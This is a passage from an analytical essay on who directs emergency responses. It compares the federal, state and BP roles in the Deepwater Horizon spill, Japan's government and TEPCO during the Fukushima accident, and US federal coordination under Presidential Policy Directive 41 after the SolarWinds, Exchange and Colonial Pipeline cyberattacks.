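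At the end of May, President Obama promised to triple the federal personnel and resources in the response. Coast Guard officers thought they had already sent everything useful, but they tripled what they could and reported on it regularly under the heading "Status on Tripling". Allen's staff felt obliged to buy every skimmer they could find, even though the crews said they had enough.

### Governors who expected to lead

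Under the Stafford Act, a state leads the response to a disaster and the federal government supports it. The Gulf states knew this system well from hurricanes. Oil spill law instead puts the federal government in charge, and few elected officials on the coast understood that. Advisers to Louisiana's governor, Bobby Jindal, reportedly spent days working out which law applied.

State officials had signed the spill plans, but when a Coast Guard officer showed a plan to one official, the official reportedly answered, "I didn't sign that." The officer took this to mean that nobody had explained the plan to the official. About eleven days into the spill, Louisiana withdrew its experienced spill coordinator from the unified area command, and Governor Jindal took the post himself. Every state decision then had to go through his office. The other Gulf governors also took over the role at some point,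 though the conflict was worst in Louisiana.

The parishes had no defined role. The Coast Guard captain responsible for Morgan City said he had regularly invited them to planning meetings but they seldom came, while parish representatives said they had not been invited to the exercises. Allen had taken part in a 2002 exercise in New Orleans that simulated a blowout about 80 miles from the Macondo site, but no mayors or parish presidents participated.

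Most of the arguments were about boom, the floating barrier that keeps oil off a shore. Jindal said he had asked for 5 million feet and had received 786,185. The Coast Guard wanted to put boom where oil was likely to arrive, but people could see boom from the beach, and they judged how much the government cared by how much of it they saw. An instruction went out to "keep the parishes happy". Crews laid boom in channels where the current made it useless, and in marshes where a storm could drive it into the grass.

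BP made matters worse by giving Louisiana, Mississippi, Alabama and Florida $25 million each on 5 May, outside the unified command. States and parishes used some of the money to buy boom, which left less for the coordinator to send where it was most needed. When the Coast Guard tried to remove boom ahead of a tropical storm in July, Billy Nungesser, the president of Plaquemines Parish, threatened to slash the trucks' tires. He later said he had been joking. Other parish presidents forbade anyone to take equipment out of their parishes, and Coast Guard members faced threats of arrest. Federal law gave the coordinator command of the response, but that authority was of limited use when local officials obstructed crews on the ground.

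The Coast Guard eventually sent 34 liaison officers to work with elected officials, according to *Critical Lessons from the Federal Response to the Gulf Oil Spill* (Carafano and Kaniewski, 2010). Carafano and Kaniewski visited the Gulf that summer and thought the liaisons worked well in most places. They also wanted Congress to give governors more power by rewriting spill law on the model of the Stafford Act. Their own account weighs against this, because they describe states competing for boom when there was not enough for everyone, and a response led by five governors would have had nobody to ration it. A stronger argument for changing the law is that a hurricane could have thrown oil onto the land that summer, and both spill law and the Stafford Act would then have applied to the same debris. Allen thought the government had to reconcile the two systems before the next large spill.

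### Louisiana's sand berms

On 8 May Jindal and Nungesser proposed using dredges to build walls of sand, called berms, along Louisiana's barrier islands. Nungesser argued that crews could clean oil off sand much more easily than out of wetlands. He wanted BP to pay and met its executives to discuss this.

The plan needed two federal approvals. The Army Corps of Engineers had to issue a permit, and it hesitated because even temporary berms might disrupt the tides. The coordinator also had to accept the berms as a way of removing oil, or BP would not have to pay for them. The state filed its request on 11 May and revised it three days later. Nungesser's complaints about the delay made national headlines on 21 May, and the Corps issued emergency permits on 27 May.

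BP then provided the money, an estimated $360 million, at the coordinator's direction. On 22 June the federal government stopped the dredging, and Nungesser accused it of leaving the coast defenseless. A week later the Corps let the work resume at a more distant site.

BP had little say once the coordinator had decided, and Louisiana did not have to weigh the cost because somebody else was paying. Only federal officials had a reason to refuse, and the public already blamed them for doing too little. Allen's interagency group reviewed 24 shoreline projects, worth more than $500 million, against the criteria in the Clean Water Act. But he also acknowledged that a daily conference call with the governors had driven many tactical decisions, including those about berms. He expected some measures that state and local officials had taken on their own to prove ineffective and perhaps cause lasting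 ecological harm.

### Keeping the well shut

After the top kill failed, BP's engineers met through the night of 28 May, partly behind closed doors, to work out why. Lars Herbst of MMS and Kevin Cook, a Coast Guard admiral whom Allen had sent to Houston, walked into one of the meetings and said they had a right to be there. This surprised BP's staff, because officials had not insisted on attending before. From then on, scientists from the national laboratories and the U.S. Geological Survey examined BP's plans in detail. A group of advisers under Steven Chu, the energy secretary and a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, pressed BP to prepare for the worst case.

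None of these scientists had a place in the National Contingency Plan, which gives the Department of Energy no role in an oil spill. At first they had little contact with the regulators. The laboratory team worked on the eighteenth floor of BP's building and MMS on the third, and one MMS employee went more than two months without dealing with the team. Tooms thought the scientists slowed the work down. Some of their requests did waste time, such as one for a pressure gauge that probably froze and recorded nothing useful.

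By July BP was ready to fit a capping stack, a compact set of valves that could close the well completely. As in May, the worry was that closing the top might push oil out through the rock if the well's lining had holes. A pressure test could show whether the well was leaking, because pressure would rise higher in a sound well. The only gauge on the old equipment could be off by 400 pounds per square inch (psi), and the government insisted on two sensors accurate to within 2 psi.

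A team of government scientists calculated that about 100,000 barrels would have to leak into the rock before oil reached the sea floor. The government allowed for only 20,000, and together with BP it agreed on rules before the test:

- Below 6,000 psi, the well probably had major damage, and BP would have to reopen it within six hours.
- Between 6,000 and 7,500 psi, the result was uncertain, and the test could run for 24 hours.
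- Above 7,500 psi, the risk of a leak was low, and the test could run for 48 hours.

Allen authorized the test on 12 July. The next day, about two hours before it was due to start, Exxon and Shell raised risks that neither BP nor the government had considered. Neither company had any authority, but Chu wanted their concerns answered, and Allen postponed the test for a day while scientists consulted more experts. The scientists judged the risks manageable. After another day's delay to repair a small leak, BP closed the valves at 2:25 p.m. on 15 July.

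The pressure settled just above 6,600 psi, in the uncertain range, and rose slowly. One scientist calculated that this meant a leak of about 3,500 barrels a day. Within an hour and a half, Chu's advisers agreed that the Coast Guard should order BP to reopen the well. One of them, the physicist Richard Garwin, wondered whether it was already too late. BP heard about the advisers' conclusion and called Herbst, who looked at the data and agreed that the well should stay shut overnight.

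Allen, Cook, Chu and other senior officials then discussed what to do. Cook prevailed by reminding the others that they had foreseen a reading like this one and had agreed to let the test run for 24 hours. The estimated leak rate supports his argument, since at 3,500 barrels a day a leak would have taken nearly six days to reach the government's limit of 20,000 barrels and about four weeks to reach 100,000. But the estimate could have been wrong, and several advisers doubted that the monitoring would detect a leak in time.

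That evening, a Geological Survey scientist in Houston photographed the pressure curve with his phone and sent it to a colleague in California, Paul Hsieh. Overnight, Hsieh built a model of the oil reservoir. It showed that the pressure was low because so much oil had already escaped, so there was no need to assume a leak. He used the improved flow estimate of 55,000 barrels a day, which therefore helped to keep the well closed. In the morning Hsieh and BP each presented their case. The officials left the valves shut, reviewing the decision every six hours, and never had to reopen them. BP filled the well with mud and cement in early August, and on 19 September Allen declared it dead.

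That night BP proposed actions and operated the well, other companies criticized the proposals, scientists analyzed the data, and Allen could reject what BP proposed. A rule they had all accepted while they were calm settled the disagreement. If the officials had decided on the pressure reading alone, Hsieh might not have had the night to do his analysis.

### What the reviews found

The commission's staff concluded that officials had set up the command too slowly, partly because they thought BP would soon control the well. The staff also criticized senior officials for pushing aside the national and regional panels that the plan had created to advise the coordinator. They found that neither the industry nor the government had been ready for a deepwater blowout, and that there was no effective oversight of the work on the well until late May. They were nevertheless impressed by how quickly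 the scientists had learned to supervise BP. Both papers are drafts, and their findings are not binding on the commissioners.

Coast Guard reviewers were less critical of the system. The *On Scene Coordinator Report Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill*, by a team of mostly Coast Guard officers, found that some branches of the Houma and Mobile command posts had grown so large that they became management teams themselves, which stretched ICS doctrine. The U.S. Coast Guard's slides, *Major Lessons Learned during Deepwater Horizon*, call the basic ideas of ICS "effective and appropriate" and list gaps in training, information management and guidance for the unified area command. Allen thought that the law and the plan had served the country well and that Congress should leave their basic structure alone. He wanted the president to appoint future national commanders, and he wanted the post to include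 the power to direct a polluter.

Allen thought the main problem was that officials did not know the plan. He had a good example in the government's exercise for a spill of national significance in March 2010, a month before the blowout, in which no cabinet-level leaders took part. But unfamiliarity with the plan can't explain why MMS had no engineers who could judge the top kill.

### Whether BP belonged in the command

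Many people could not accept that the company responsible for the disaster was helping to run the response. BP and the Coast Guard held joint press conferences at first. On 29 April a Coast Guard admiral called BP "our partner", and Napolitano corrected her in front of reporters: "They are not our partner!" The joint conferences later stopped, and Allen gave the briefings alone.

Accounts from people involved in the response supported the critics. Devon Humphrey, who teaches emergency management and worked on maps at the Houma post, told Government Technology's *Gulf of Mexico Oil Spill Prompts Debate on NIMS, Unified Response* that BP kept data about boom and about water and wildlife samples behind its own firewall. He said BP's people later asked that he not return. Humphrey was a party to the dispute, but others described similar problems. Government officials in Houston found that BP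 answered their questions but volunteered little, so they had to know what to ask for. George Haddow, a disaster consultant, doubted that the designers of the national system had imagined a member that had caused the disaster.

Gerald Baron, whose company supplied the response's public information system, thought the White House had done the damage by attacking BP in public. He warned that other companies would be less willing to cooperate in future as a result. His concern is fair, but a company facing penalties for each barrel spilled already has reasons to be guarded.

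Allen replied that people had misunderstood BP's role. The responsible party, he said, pays for the response and does the work under federal direction. He called the public's refusal to accept this the "political and social nullification" of the national plan. For a while he suggested that in a very large spill, an independent person with no ties to shareholders might represent the polluter and approve its spending. He dropped the idea in his final report because the press had read it as a recommendation to change the law, and he did not want distrust of BP to undermine a system that had worked in thousands of smaller spills.

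The commission's staff suggested that a polluter's role should depend on the subject. The polluter could keep a large role where it knows most, as at the wellhead, while the government would watch more closely, or do the work itself, where the polluter gains from a particular answer. Under this approach BP would have stayed in the unified command, but government scientists would have measured the flow from the start. An independent representative could have settled disputes about money but would still have needed engineers from BP or another oil company to judge whether the well would hold.

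## Fukushima: the plant operator, the regulator and the prime minister

Eleven months after the Gulf blowout, Japan's government came to depend on a company much as American officials had depended on BP. Only the staff and contractors of the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) knew how to run the reactors at its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut nearly all the plant's power, and they could no longer keep the reactors cool. Over the next four days the fuel melted in three reactors, and explosions wrecked three reactor buildings.

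Japanese law was fairly clear about who was in charge, but the prime minister's office advised the plant by telephone on technical matters while knowing very little about what was happening there.

### Who was meant to decide

Japan had passed a special law on nuclear emergencies in 1999, after an accident at a nuclear fuel factory. The law and the plans based on it divided the work as follows:

- The site superintendent, Masao Yoshida, decided what to do at the reactors. TEPCO's plan let him go beyond his normal authority if the emergency required it.
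- TEPCO's head office in Tokyo supported him with advice, people and equipment.
- The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), the regulator, belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. It judged whether an event was a nuclear emergency and staffed the national headquarters.
- The prime minister declared the emergency and headed that headquarters.
- A local headquarters under a senior vice-minister worked with the prefecture, the towns and TEPCO from an off-site center near the plant.

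*Emergency Responses Required and Taken by Governments and Other Bodies*, a chapter in the reports of the government's Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, describes this division of labor. The prime minister had broad powers under the version of the *Act on Special Measures Concerning Nuclear Emergency Preparedness* (1999, translated by Japanese Law Translation) then in force. He could give "necessary instructions" to a nuclear operator if he found it especially necessary for a quick and accurate response. The law made no exception for technical questions.

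The first step, declaring an emergency, was slow. The economy minister, Banri Kaieda, asked Prime Minister Naoto Kan at about 17:42 to make the declaration, which the law required Kan to do immediately. Kan asked about the reactors and the law, and the officials couldn't answer many of his questions. He then left for a meeting of party leaders, and the government issued the declaration at 19:03.

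### The off-site center

The off-site center was about 5 km from the plant. The earthquake cut its power and broke the pump that fed its emergency generator, so the staff moved next door until early the next morning. By noon on 12 March, the government's only working lines there were satellite phones. Motohisa Ikeda, the vice-minister who was to run the local headquarters, left Tokyo by car at about 17:00 on the first day, got stuck in traffic and arrived by helicopter around midnight.

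The planners had prepared for a nuclear accident in an otherwise undamaged region. Only one of the six nearby towns that should have sent people did so, because the others were dealing with the tsunami and the evacuation. The center's maps covered a radius of 10 km, which was too small once the evacuation zone grew to 20 km. The building also had no filters against radioactive particles, although another ministry had warned in 2009 that several such centers lacked protection. Food, water and fuel ran short, radiation rose, and on 15 March the staff moved to the prefectural government's offices.

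Earthquake damage doesn't explain why Ikeda lacked legal authority. He could give instructions to towns only if the prime minister delegated that power to him, a step that the government rehearsed in its yearly drills. NISA officials had a draft announcement of the delegation with them when they asked Kan to declare the emergency, but they didn't ask him to approve it. They e-mailed it to his office, where nobody followed it up. The local headquarters asked repeatedly whether the delegation had gone through and never got a clear answer. It eventually agreed with NISA's staff in Tokyo to assume that it had, and made evacuation decisions that it probably had no legal power to make.

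### Venting reactor 1

With the local headquarters barely working, decisions moved to Tokyo. Senior officials from the ministries gathered in the basement of the prime minister's office, where mobile phones didn't work. Kan and a few ministers met separately, first on a mezzanine above the basement and later on the fifth floor. Ichiro Takekuro, a senior TEPCO executive sent to give a short briefing, became their link to the plant, using his own mobile phone. The group learned from television that reactor 1's building had exploded.

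NISA was no better informed. TEPCO's head office and the off-site center could both follow the plant over the company's videoconference system, but almost nobody in NISA's emergency center knew this, and the center had no terminals for it until 31 March. NISA's inspectors left the plant at about 5:00 on 12 March, when rising radiation meant they could no longer use their satellite phone.

That night, pressure was rising dangerously in the steel vessel around reactor 1. TEPCO wanted to vent it, deliberately releasing radioactive steam so that the vessel wouldn't burst. The ministers agreed, but venting was delayed for hours because workers had to open the valves without power, in darkness and high radiation, and plant staff were also waiting for nearby residents to leave. In Tokyo the delay looked like reluctance. In the morning, Kaieda issued a formal order to vent. The Investigation Committee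 found that the order had practically no influence, because plant staff were already trying to vent.

Kan decided to visit the plant because he thought his office had to make decisions without knowing the conditions there, and he believed he understood nuclear technology better than the other ministers. His chief cabinet secretary, Yukio Edano, warned him that he might face political criticism. Kan left at 6:15 with the chair of the Nuclear Safety Commission, the government's panel of expert advisers, and met Yoshida at the plant at 7:11. Yoshida promised to vent the reactor.

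It's hard to show that the visit delayed the venting, since the workers faced the same valves and radiation either way. But it took up the plant manager's time, and Ikeda and a TEPCO vice-president left the off-site center to join the meeting. The head of the government and its chief technical adviser were also away from Tokyo at a critical point. Kan still had a serious reason to go, because every channel that should have kept him informed had failed.

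### Seawater

By the afternoon of 12 March the plant was running out of fresh water for reactor 1, and Yoshida turned to seawater, which could ruin the reactor permanently. Critics have said that TEPCO hesitated because of that risk. TEPCO replied in *The Decision to Inject Seawater* (2011) that cooling was urgent and that seawater was the only conceivable choice without fresh water.

The plant started pumping seawater shortly after 19:00. In Tokyo, Kan was still discussing the idea and wanted to know whether seawater could restart a nuclear chain reaction. Takekuro called Yoshida, learned the pumps were already running, and told him to stop because the prime minister hadn't yet approved. Head office agreed. Yoshida announced over the videoconference that he was stopping, but he had quietly told his staff to carry on, and the pumps kept running. TEPCO's managers didn't find out until May.

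Nobody with clear authority had told Yoshida to stop. Kan could have issued an instruction under the 1999 law, and he would at least have been accountable for it, but he hadn't. Takekuro was passing on his impression of what the prime minister's office wanted, and under TEPCO's own plan, head office's role was to support the superintendent.

Yoshida is often praised for secretly ignoring the instruction, and he was probably right about the engineering. But it was an alarming way to run an emergency. Another manager who did the same might be wrong, and for a while the people in Tokyo believed that reactor 1 was getting no water and could have based other decisions on that.

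Most of the advice from Tokyo did less harm than this, because Yoshida had usually already reached the same conclusion. When it conflicted with what he and head office thought necessary, as it did several times, they generally treated it as an instruction. According to the Investigation Committee, this happened with decisions about lowering the pressure in reactor 2 and getting water into it, and about using fresh water in reactor 3.

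Politicians have reason to get involved in such decisions, because a company may put off a step that destroys an expensive reactor, and the government has to answer for everyone downwind. These reasons support giving the company a deadline or ordering it to accept the loss. They don't support having a minister choose between fresh water and seawater using information that is hours old.

### Did TEPCO mean to leave?

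On the night of 14 March Yoshida feared for the lives of the people on site. He thought that everyone except those needed to control the reactors might have to leave, and he discussed this with head office. TEPCO's president, Masataka Shimizu, then telephoned Kaieda, Edano and the head of NISA to say that an evacuation might become necessary, but he did not clearly say that essential staff would stay.

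The head of NISA understood that some workers might leave, but Kaieda and Edano understood that TEPCO wanted to abandon the plant. Edano thought that refusing would amount to asking workers to risk their lives, so he took the question to Kan at about 3:00. Kan said at once that a total evacuation was unacceptable, because TEPCO could then lose control of both this plant and its sister plant nearby. He summoned Shimizu, who arrived at about 4:00. Asked whether he meant to evacuate, Shimizu replied, "That's not what we're thinking."

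The Investigation Committee reviewed TEPCO's videoconference recordings and interviewed the people involved. Some remarks pointed towards a full evacuation, such as an executive's question about when "all the people" would leave. But staff were also arranging fire engines and planning to reconnect the power over the following days, which makes little sense if the company was about to abandon the plant. The committee could not confirm that TEPCO had considered a total withdrawal or establish exactly what Shimizu had told the two ministers. Several officials found it odd that a company president would telephone ministers in the middle of the night about a partial evacuation. The committee explained this by noting that Kan and Edano had already reprimanded Shimizu for being slow to share information.

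A misunderstanding seems the most likely explanation. Whether workers should stay was also a different kind of question from the one about seawater. How many people it takes to keep a reactor cool is a technical matter, but an elected leader can reasonably claim the decision whether to ask them to stay when they might die, in order to protect millions of others. Edano seems to have recognized this, since he took the question to Kan on the grounds that it needed the person who could make the ultimate decision.

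### Ministers in the operator's office

Kan no longer trusted TEPCO to keep him informed. At the same meeting he proposed a joint headquarters inside the company's building, and Shimizu agreed. At about 5:30 on 15 March Kan went there and announced it to the staff, with himself as head and Kaieda and Shimizu as deputies. He told them that "evacuation is not an option" with Japan's survival at stake.

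The prime minister's advisers had worked out that he could order TEPCO to set up the joint headquarters under the 1999 law. Because Shimizu agreed to it, no order was needed, and the headquarters had no legal standing of its own.

The joint headquarters mostly changed the flow of information. Ministers and officials could now watch the same videoconference as TEPCO's managers and question them in person. Some people in Kan's group and at TEPCO said communication became smoother. From late March, joint teams worked on problems such as contaminated water, and NISA staff sat in on them to speed up approvals, though a regulator that helps draw up a plan is in a weaker position to reject it. From 25 April the headquarters also held joint press conferences. The Coast Guard had begun holding them with BP about a year earlier and had since dropped them.

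TEPCO's staff still ran the reactors, and the joint headquarters did not bring order to the public agencies. From 17 March, soldiers, Tokyo's police and the Tokyo Fire Department sprayed water on the used fuel pools, but they got in each other's way because nobody was sure who gave the orders. Kan settled this on 20 March with a formal instruction that put the military in control of the on-site operation. He had also been appointing outside advisers. A team around one of them, Professor Toshiso Kosako, sent the authorities about 60 recommendations in under three weeks, leaving them unsure what legal weight these had.

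It's hard to say how much the joint headquarters helped the plant itself. By the time it opened, the fuel in three reactors had melted, and the last big explosion came that same morning. If ministers had sat beside TEPCO's managers from the first evening, they would have known why the venting was slow, and Kan might have stayed in Tokyo, but the ministers could also have interfered more easily.

### What the inquiries concluded

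Parliament appointed its own commission, known as NAIIC, which published *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* in 2012. It was the harshest on the prime minister's office. It found that the office had bypassed the planned chain of command by dealing directly with TEPCO and the plant, and that Kan's visit had taken up the staff's time and confused the line of command. But it also blamed TEPCO's head office for simply relaying what Kan's office wanted. It found no evidence that TEPCO had decided on a full withdrawal, so it doubted that Kan had prevented one. Its main conclusion, quoted in beSpacific's *Report*, was that the accident was "manmade" and that its root causes lay in organizations and regulation, not in any individual's competence.

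The government's committee was less critical of the interventions' effects, finding that most of the advice made little difference. But much like NAIIC, it thought the operator should handle the response on site and the government should step in only if that response was inadequate, rather than take direct command from the start.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's report, *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), said little about Kan's conduct. It focused on the lack of arrangements for responding to a nuclear accident and a natural disaster at the same time, and recommended that countries define the roles of operators and of local and national authorities and test them in regular exercises. This is sound advice, though Japan had already defined most of these roles by 2011 and held a drill every year.

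A private commission that reported in February 2012 gave Kan more credit. Yoichi Funabashi, who organized it, thought Kan's demand that TEPCO not give up had saved Japan. This assumes that TEPCO might really have left the plant, which neither official inquiry could establish. In the foreword to Asia Pacific Initiative's *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2022), Funabashi called the accident a management crisis and saw the same lack of an effective command structure in Japan's response to Covid-19.

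### A limit on the prime minister's power

In September 2012 Japan replaced both NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, an independent commission outside the economy ministry. Parliament also amended the emergency law, the *Act on Special Measures for Responding to Nuclear Disasters* (1999). In Japanese Law Translation's text, which includes amendments up to 2021, the prime minister still heads the headquarters and can give instructions to operators, but those instructions can't cover the content of technical judgments the authority must make to keep a nuclear facility safe. The authority's chair is now one of the headquarters' vice chairs. According to Japan's Cabinet Office, the authority has primary responsibility for technical decisions, while the ministries obtain equipment and manage everything outside the plant under the prime minister's direction.

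This is narrower than the British rule that ministers do not steer a salvage. It protects the regulator's judgment directly but the plant manager only indirectly. The authority could still give the manager a bad order, although it should at least understand the question. The amendment also limits only formal instructions, and the call about the seawater wasn't one. A manager who got such a call today could answer that the matter belongs to the authority, and that might be enough if head office backed him.

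A dispute like the one over withdrawal would be harder to settle. The authority could presumably say how many workers a reactor needs, and the prime minister could say that the country needs them to stay. The article that limits the prime minister's power doesn't specify who decides where the technical judgment ends.

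## Large cyberattacks: several lead agencies and no commander

After the Fukushima accident, Japan barred its prime minister from giving nuclear operators instructions on technical safety judgments. Such a rule would seldom matter in a cyberattack on an American company, because officials do not normally give the company instructions. The company decides what to switch off, when to restart and whether to pay a ransom, while federal agencies pursue the attacker and offer help.

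There are practical reasons for not having a single commander. A cyberattack can hit thousands of organizations in a day, there is no site to close off, and the people who understand a network best usually work for its owner. But the owner doesn't bear all the consequences. When a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down its fuel pipeline in May 2021, drivers on the East Coast faced gasoline shortages.

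### Presidential Policy Directive 41

President Barack Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 41 on 26 July 2016. Lisa Monaco, his homeland security adviser, hoped it would help with a question she heard too often after attacks, "who do I call for help?", according to MeriTalk, a trade publication. The answer was more than one agency. The White House's *Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) divides the federal work into tasks that run at the same time, each with its own lead agency:

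- The Justice Department, acting through the FBI, leads threat response. Its investigators collect evidence, work out who is responsible and try to disrupt the attack.
- The Department of Homeland Security leads asset response, which means helping victims protect and repair their systems and finding others with the same weakness. Its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress created in 2018, now does this work.
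- The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support, which includes analyzing trends and finding gaps in what the government knows.

A federal agency that is a victim also manages the effects on its own operations. If the victim is a private company, the government "typically will not play a role" in that work. Officials also generally leave it to the company to tell the public and other firms about the attack.

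The first two lead agencies can have conflicting goals. An investigator may want to watch an intruder for a few days to see where the stolen data goes, while the specialist helping the victim wants to lock the intruder out at once. Under the directive, responders should balance the investigation against a quick return to normal, but it doesn't specify which comes first. The victim usually decides, because it controls the network.

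The agencies form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group for a "significant" incident, meaning one likely to do demonstrable harm to interests such as national security, the economy or public health. Senior White House committees can order one, as can any two agencies that normally take part in national cyber policy. A group is required if the attack hits infrastructure whose failure could be catastrophic for a region or the country. It normally includes the three leads and the agency responsible for the affected industry, such as the Energy Department for fuel pipelines. State governments, foreign partners and companies may join if the incident calls for it.

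### How this differs from incident command

The cyber group has no operations chief like the one at a shared wildfire, although its name sounds like unified command and the directive's annex requires agencies to keep staff trained in the National Incident Management System. Each agency keeps operational control of its own people and equipment unless the agency heads agree otherwise. The group is meant to produce unity of effort without changing anyone's command responsibilities.

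Unlike the fire agencies, the federal agencies have a way to settle disputes among themselves. The White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) sends disputes to the Cyber Response Group, a panel of senior officials from more than a dozen agencies, and from there to higher committees under the president. This works because the agencies share a superior, but it can't settle a dispute between the FBI and a victim company, which doesn't answer to the president.

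Even a federal agency that has been attacked decides for itself when to restart its systems. If an outage affects other agencies or the public, the White House budget office and the leads for threat and asset response send the agency a written recommendation, which it may reject.

Suppose criminals lock the computers of a hospital chain. FBI agents ask for copies of the infected machines, CISA offers technical help and warns other hospitals, and the health department works out how many patients the attack affects. If the attack is serious enough, all three join a coordination group. The chain's managers still decide whether to disconnect the remaining computers, send ambulances elsewhere or pay the ransom. During the BP oil spill, the federal coordinator could have forbidden any of BP's plans for the well. The cyber directive gives no one similar power over the hospital chain, though regulators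 keep the powers they already had.

### SolarWinds

In 2020 attackers hid malicious code in updates to Orion, a network management program made by the Texas company SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers received a tainted update, starting that March. The security company FireEye, not the government, found the intrusion while investigating a theft from its own network, and published the details on 13 December.

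That night CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to disconnect the affected versions of Orion. The order was binding, but its authority came from a law about federal networks, not from the directive. CISA could only advise the thousands of companies that used the same software.

On 16 December the FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence announced they had formed a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, with support from the National Security Agency (NSA). In a joint statement on 5 January 2021, the four agencies said the attackers were probably Russian and were gathering intelligence. They had found fewer than ten federal agencies where the intruders had gone further than their initial access. By 17 February the White House had counted nine agencies and about 100 companies.

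On 9 February Senators Mark Warner and Marco Rubio, who led the Senate Intelligence Committee, complained of a "disjointed and disorganized response" and asked for one person to lead the group, with authority to set priorities and direct resources. The White House answered that Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser, was in charge. As a member of the president's staff she could press the agencies to act, but she did not command any of them.

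GAO reviewed the response in January 2022. Agencies told its auditors that a central forum had improved coordination, but that sharing information was often slow and difficult. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, had told Congress in February 2021 that one cause of the slowness was federal contracts, which restricted Microsoft from telling one part of the government that another part had been attacked. Agencies had also kept different amounts of data about network activity, which limited the evidence.

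A commander might have waived those contract terms on the first day, or at least learned about them sooner. But nobody could have recovered data the agencies had never kept, and by December the attackers had already had access for about nine months. The main failure was in detection, which a better command structure would not have fixed.

In May 2021 President Joe Biden ordered changes to the contract terms and better record-keeping. He also created a Cyber Safety Review Board and told it to start with SolarWinds. The board instead studied a flaw in other software, Log4j, and the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025. There was therefore never an inquiry into SolarWinds like those into Katrina or Fukushima, and much of the evidence on how well the group worked comes from its own member agencies.

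### Microsoft Exchange

On 2 March 2021, while that work was still going on, Microsoft released fixes for four flaws in Exchange Server, e-mail software that organizations run on their own machines. Microsoft said a group backed by the Chinese state was exploiting the flaws. Other attackers soon exploited them too, and many left behind a "web shell", a small program that lets an intruder back in later. Installing the fixes did not remove the web shells, so server owners had to find and delete them separately. Many of these owners were small businesses and local governments with no security staff.

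The government formed a second coordination group for this attack. On 17 March the White House announced that it had, for the first time, invited private companies to take part. Two days earlier Microsoft had released a one-click tool that applied a temporary fix and scanned for intruders. According to the White House, the number of vulnerable servers in the United States fell from at least 120,000 at the peak to fewer than 10,000 about a week after the tool's release.

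Agencies in the group told GAO that bringing in companies had improved efficiency, and Neuberger credited the companies with speeding up the one-click tool. It is hard to tell from the dates how much the formal invitation added, because the companies were probably helping before their membership was announced. Heavy press coverage would also have pushed many owners to install the repair anyway.

Microsoft's position was a little like BP's in the Gulf. It had made the faulty product and was the only company that could repair it, and a high victim count was bad for its reputation. But CISA and independent security firms could scan the internet and count vulnerable servers themselves, so the government did not depend on Microsoft for the most important number the way the Coast Guard had depended on BP.

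Hundreds of servers still had web shells in April. The Justice Department obtained a warrant from a federal court in Texas, and the FBI, without first asking the owners, sent commands through the web shells that made them delete themselves. The operation was announced on 13 April. Because officials acted in the owners' place, this is the closest the United States came in these three cases to an intervention power. The operation was narrow, since the FBI did not install Microsoft's patch or remove any other malicious software, and a judge had to approve it in advance. The method suits a small, identical fix on many machines, but it would be much riskier for a change that might break some of them.

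Neuberger stood down both groups on 19 April. The next major attack came 18 days later.

### Colonial Pipeline

Shortly before 5 a.m. on 7 May 2021, an employee in Colonial Pipeline's control room found a ransom note on a computer. The company's 5,500-mile system carried about 45% of the fuel used on the East Coast. Joseph Blount, the chief executive, told the Senate a month later that a control room supervisor had ordered work to stop, and that staff had begun closing the line at about 5:55 and shut all of it by 6:10. A criminal group called DarkSide had locked business computers, and the company did not know whether the attackers could also reach the computers that ran the pipeline.

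Blount said the company contacted the FBI that morning, and the FBI brought in CISA. On 11 May, four days into the emergency, CISA's acting director, Brandon Wales, told a Senate committee that he did not think Colonial would have called his agency on its own. CISA, the lead agency for helping victims, was still waiting for technical details that it could use to protect other companies. Colonial and its private investigators might have had those details.

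On 8 May the company paid 75 bitcoin, then worth about $4.4 million. Blount testified that he understood the decision to be the company's alone and that he paid because he wanted every available means of restarting the line quickly. The FBI discourages such payments, but Neuberger told reporters on 10 May that paying was typically a private decision and that the administration was not offering further advice. In June the Justice Department recovered 63.7 of the bitcoin, or 85%, worth about $2.3 million because the price had fallen.

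Colonial restarted the line on the evening of 12 May. The line could carry up to 2.5 million barrels a day, so the shutdown had held up as much as 13 million barrels. Panic buying emptied filling stations across the Southeast. Federal officials had more power over these effects than over the pipeline. The Energy Department coordinated the work, the Transportation Department relaxed limits on truck drivers' hours, and the Environmental Protection Agency relaxed fuel rules.

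Shutting down the pipeline was probably sensible. If the control room had needed a federal official's permission, it would have kept pumping for hours with intruders possibly inside the system. It's harder to defend letting the company alone decide on the restart and the ransom. A ransom helps pay for attacks on others, and a long shutdown can cost drivers and airlines far more than it costs the pipeline's owner. Nobody with a say in either decision was responsible for weighing those costs.

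A federal commander would also have had trouble. Officials did not know Colonial's network, and a commander who forbade the ransom payment would have had to answer for the shortages if the company's backups had failed. A smaller change would be to let a regulator set a deadline for restarting the pipeline, or to require the company to hear the government's arguments before it pays a ransom.

Officials concentrated on reporting instead. Within three weeks the Transportation Security Administration, which regulates pipeline security, ordered operators to report cyber incidents to CISA within 12 hours and to name a contact who was always available. In March 2022 Congress told CISA to write rules requiring critical infrastructure companies to report serious attacks within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. These rules address the problem Wales described but leave decisions with the company.

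### A plan that stayed in draft

The National Cyber Incident Response Plan, which turns the directive into working arrangements, dates from 2016. CISA released the plan's first update on 16 December 2024, according to Federal News Network's *CISA lays out how agencies, industry should respond to major cyber incidents*. On the cover of the *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), CISA calls it a "pre-decisional draft" that does not represent the government's final position. CISA (2024) first allowed a month for comments, then extended the period to 14 February 2025.

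The plan was apparently still a draft in late 2026. According to Matthews, in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, the draft keeps the coordination group and the same division of work among the FBI, CISA and intelligence officials. It also includes a severity scale from zero to five. Level three, orange, covers incidents expected to have a measurable effect on matters such as public safety or the economy. Level five, black, covers imminent threats to essential infrastructure, the stability of the government or American lives. Even at level five, the group would coordinate the federal response without taking command of the companies involved.

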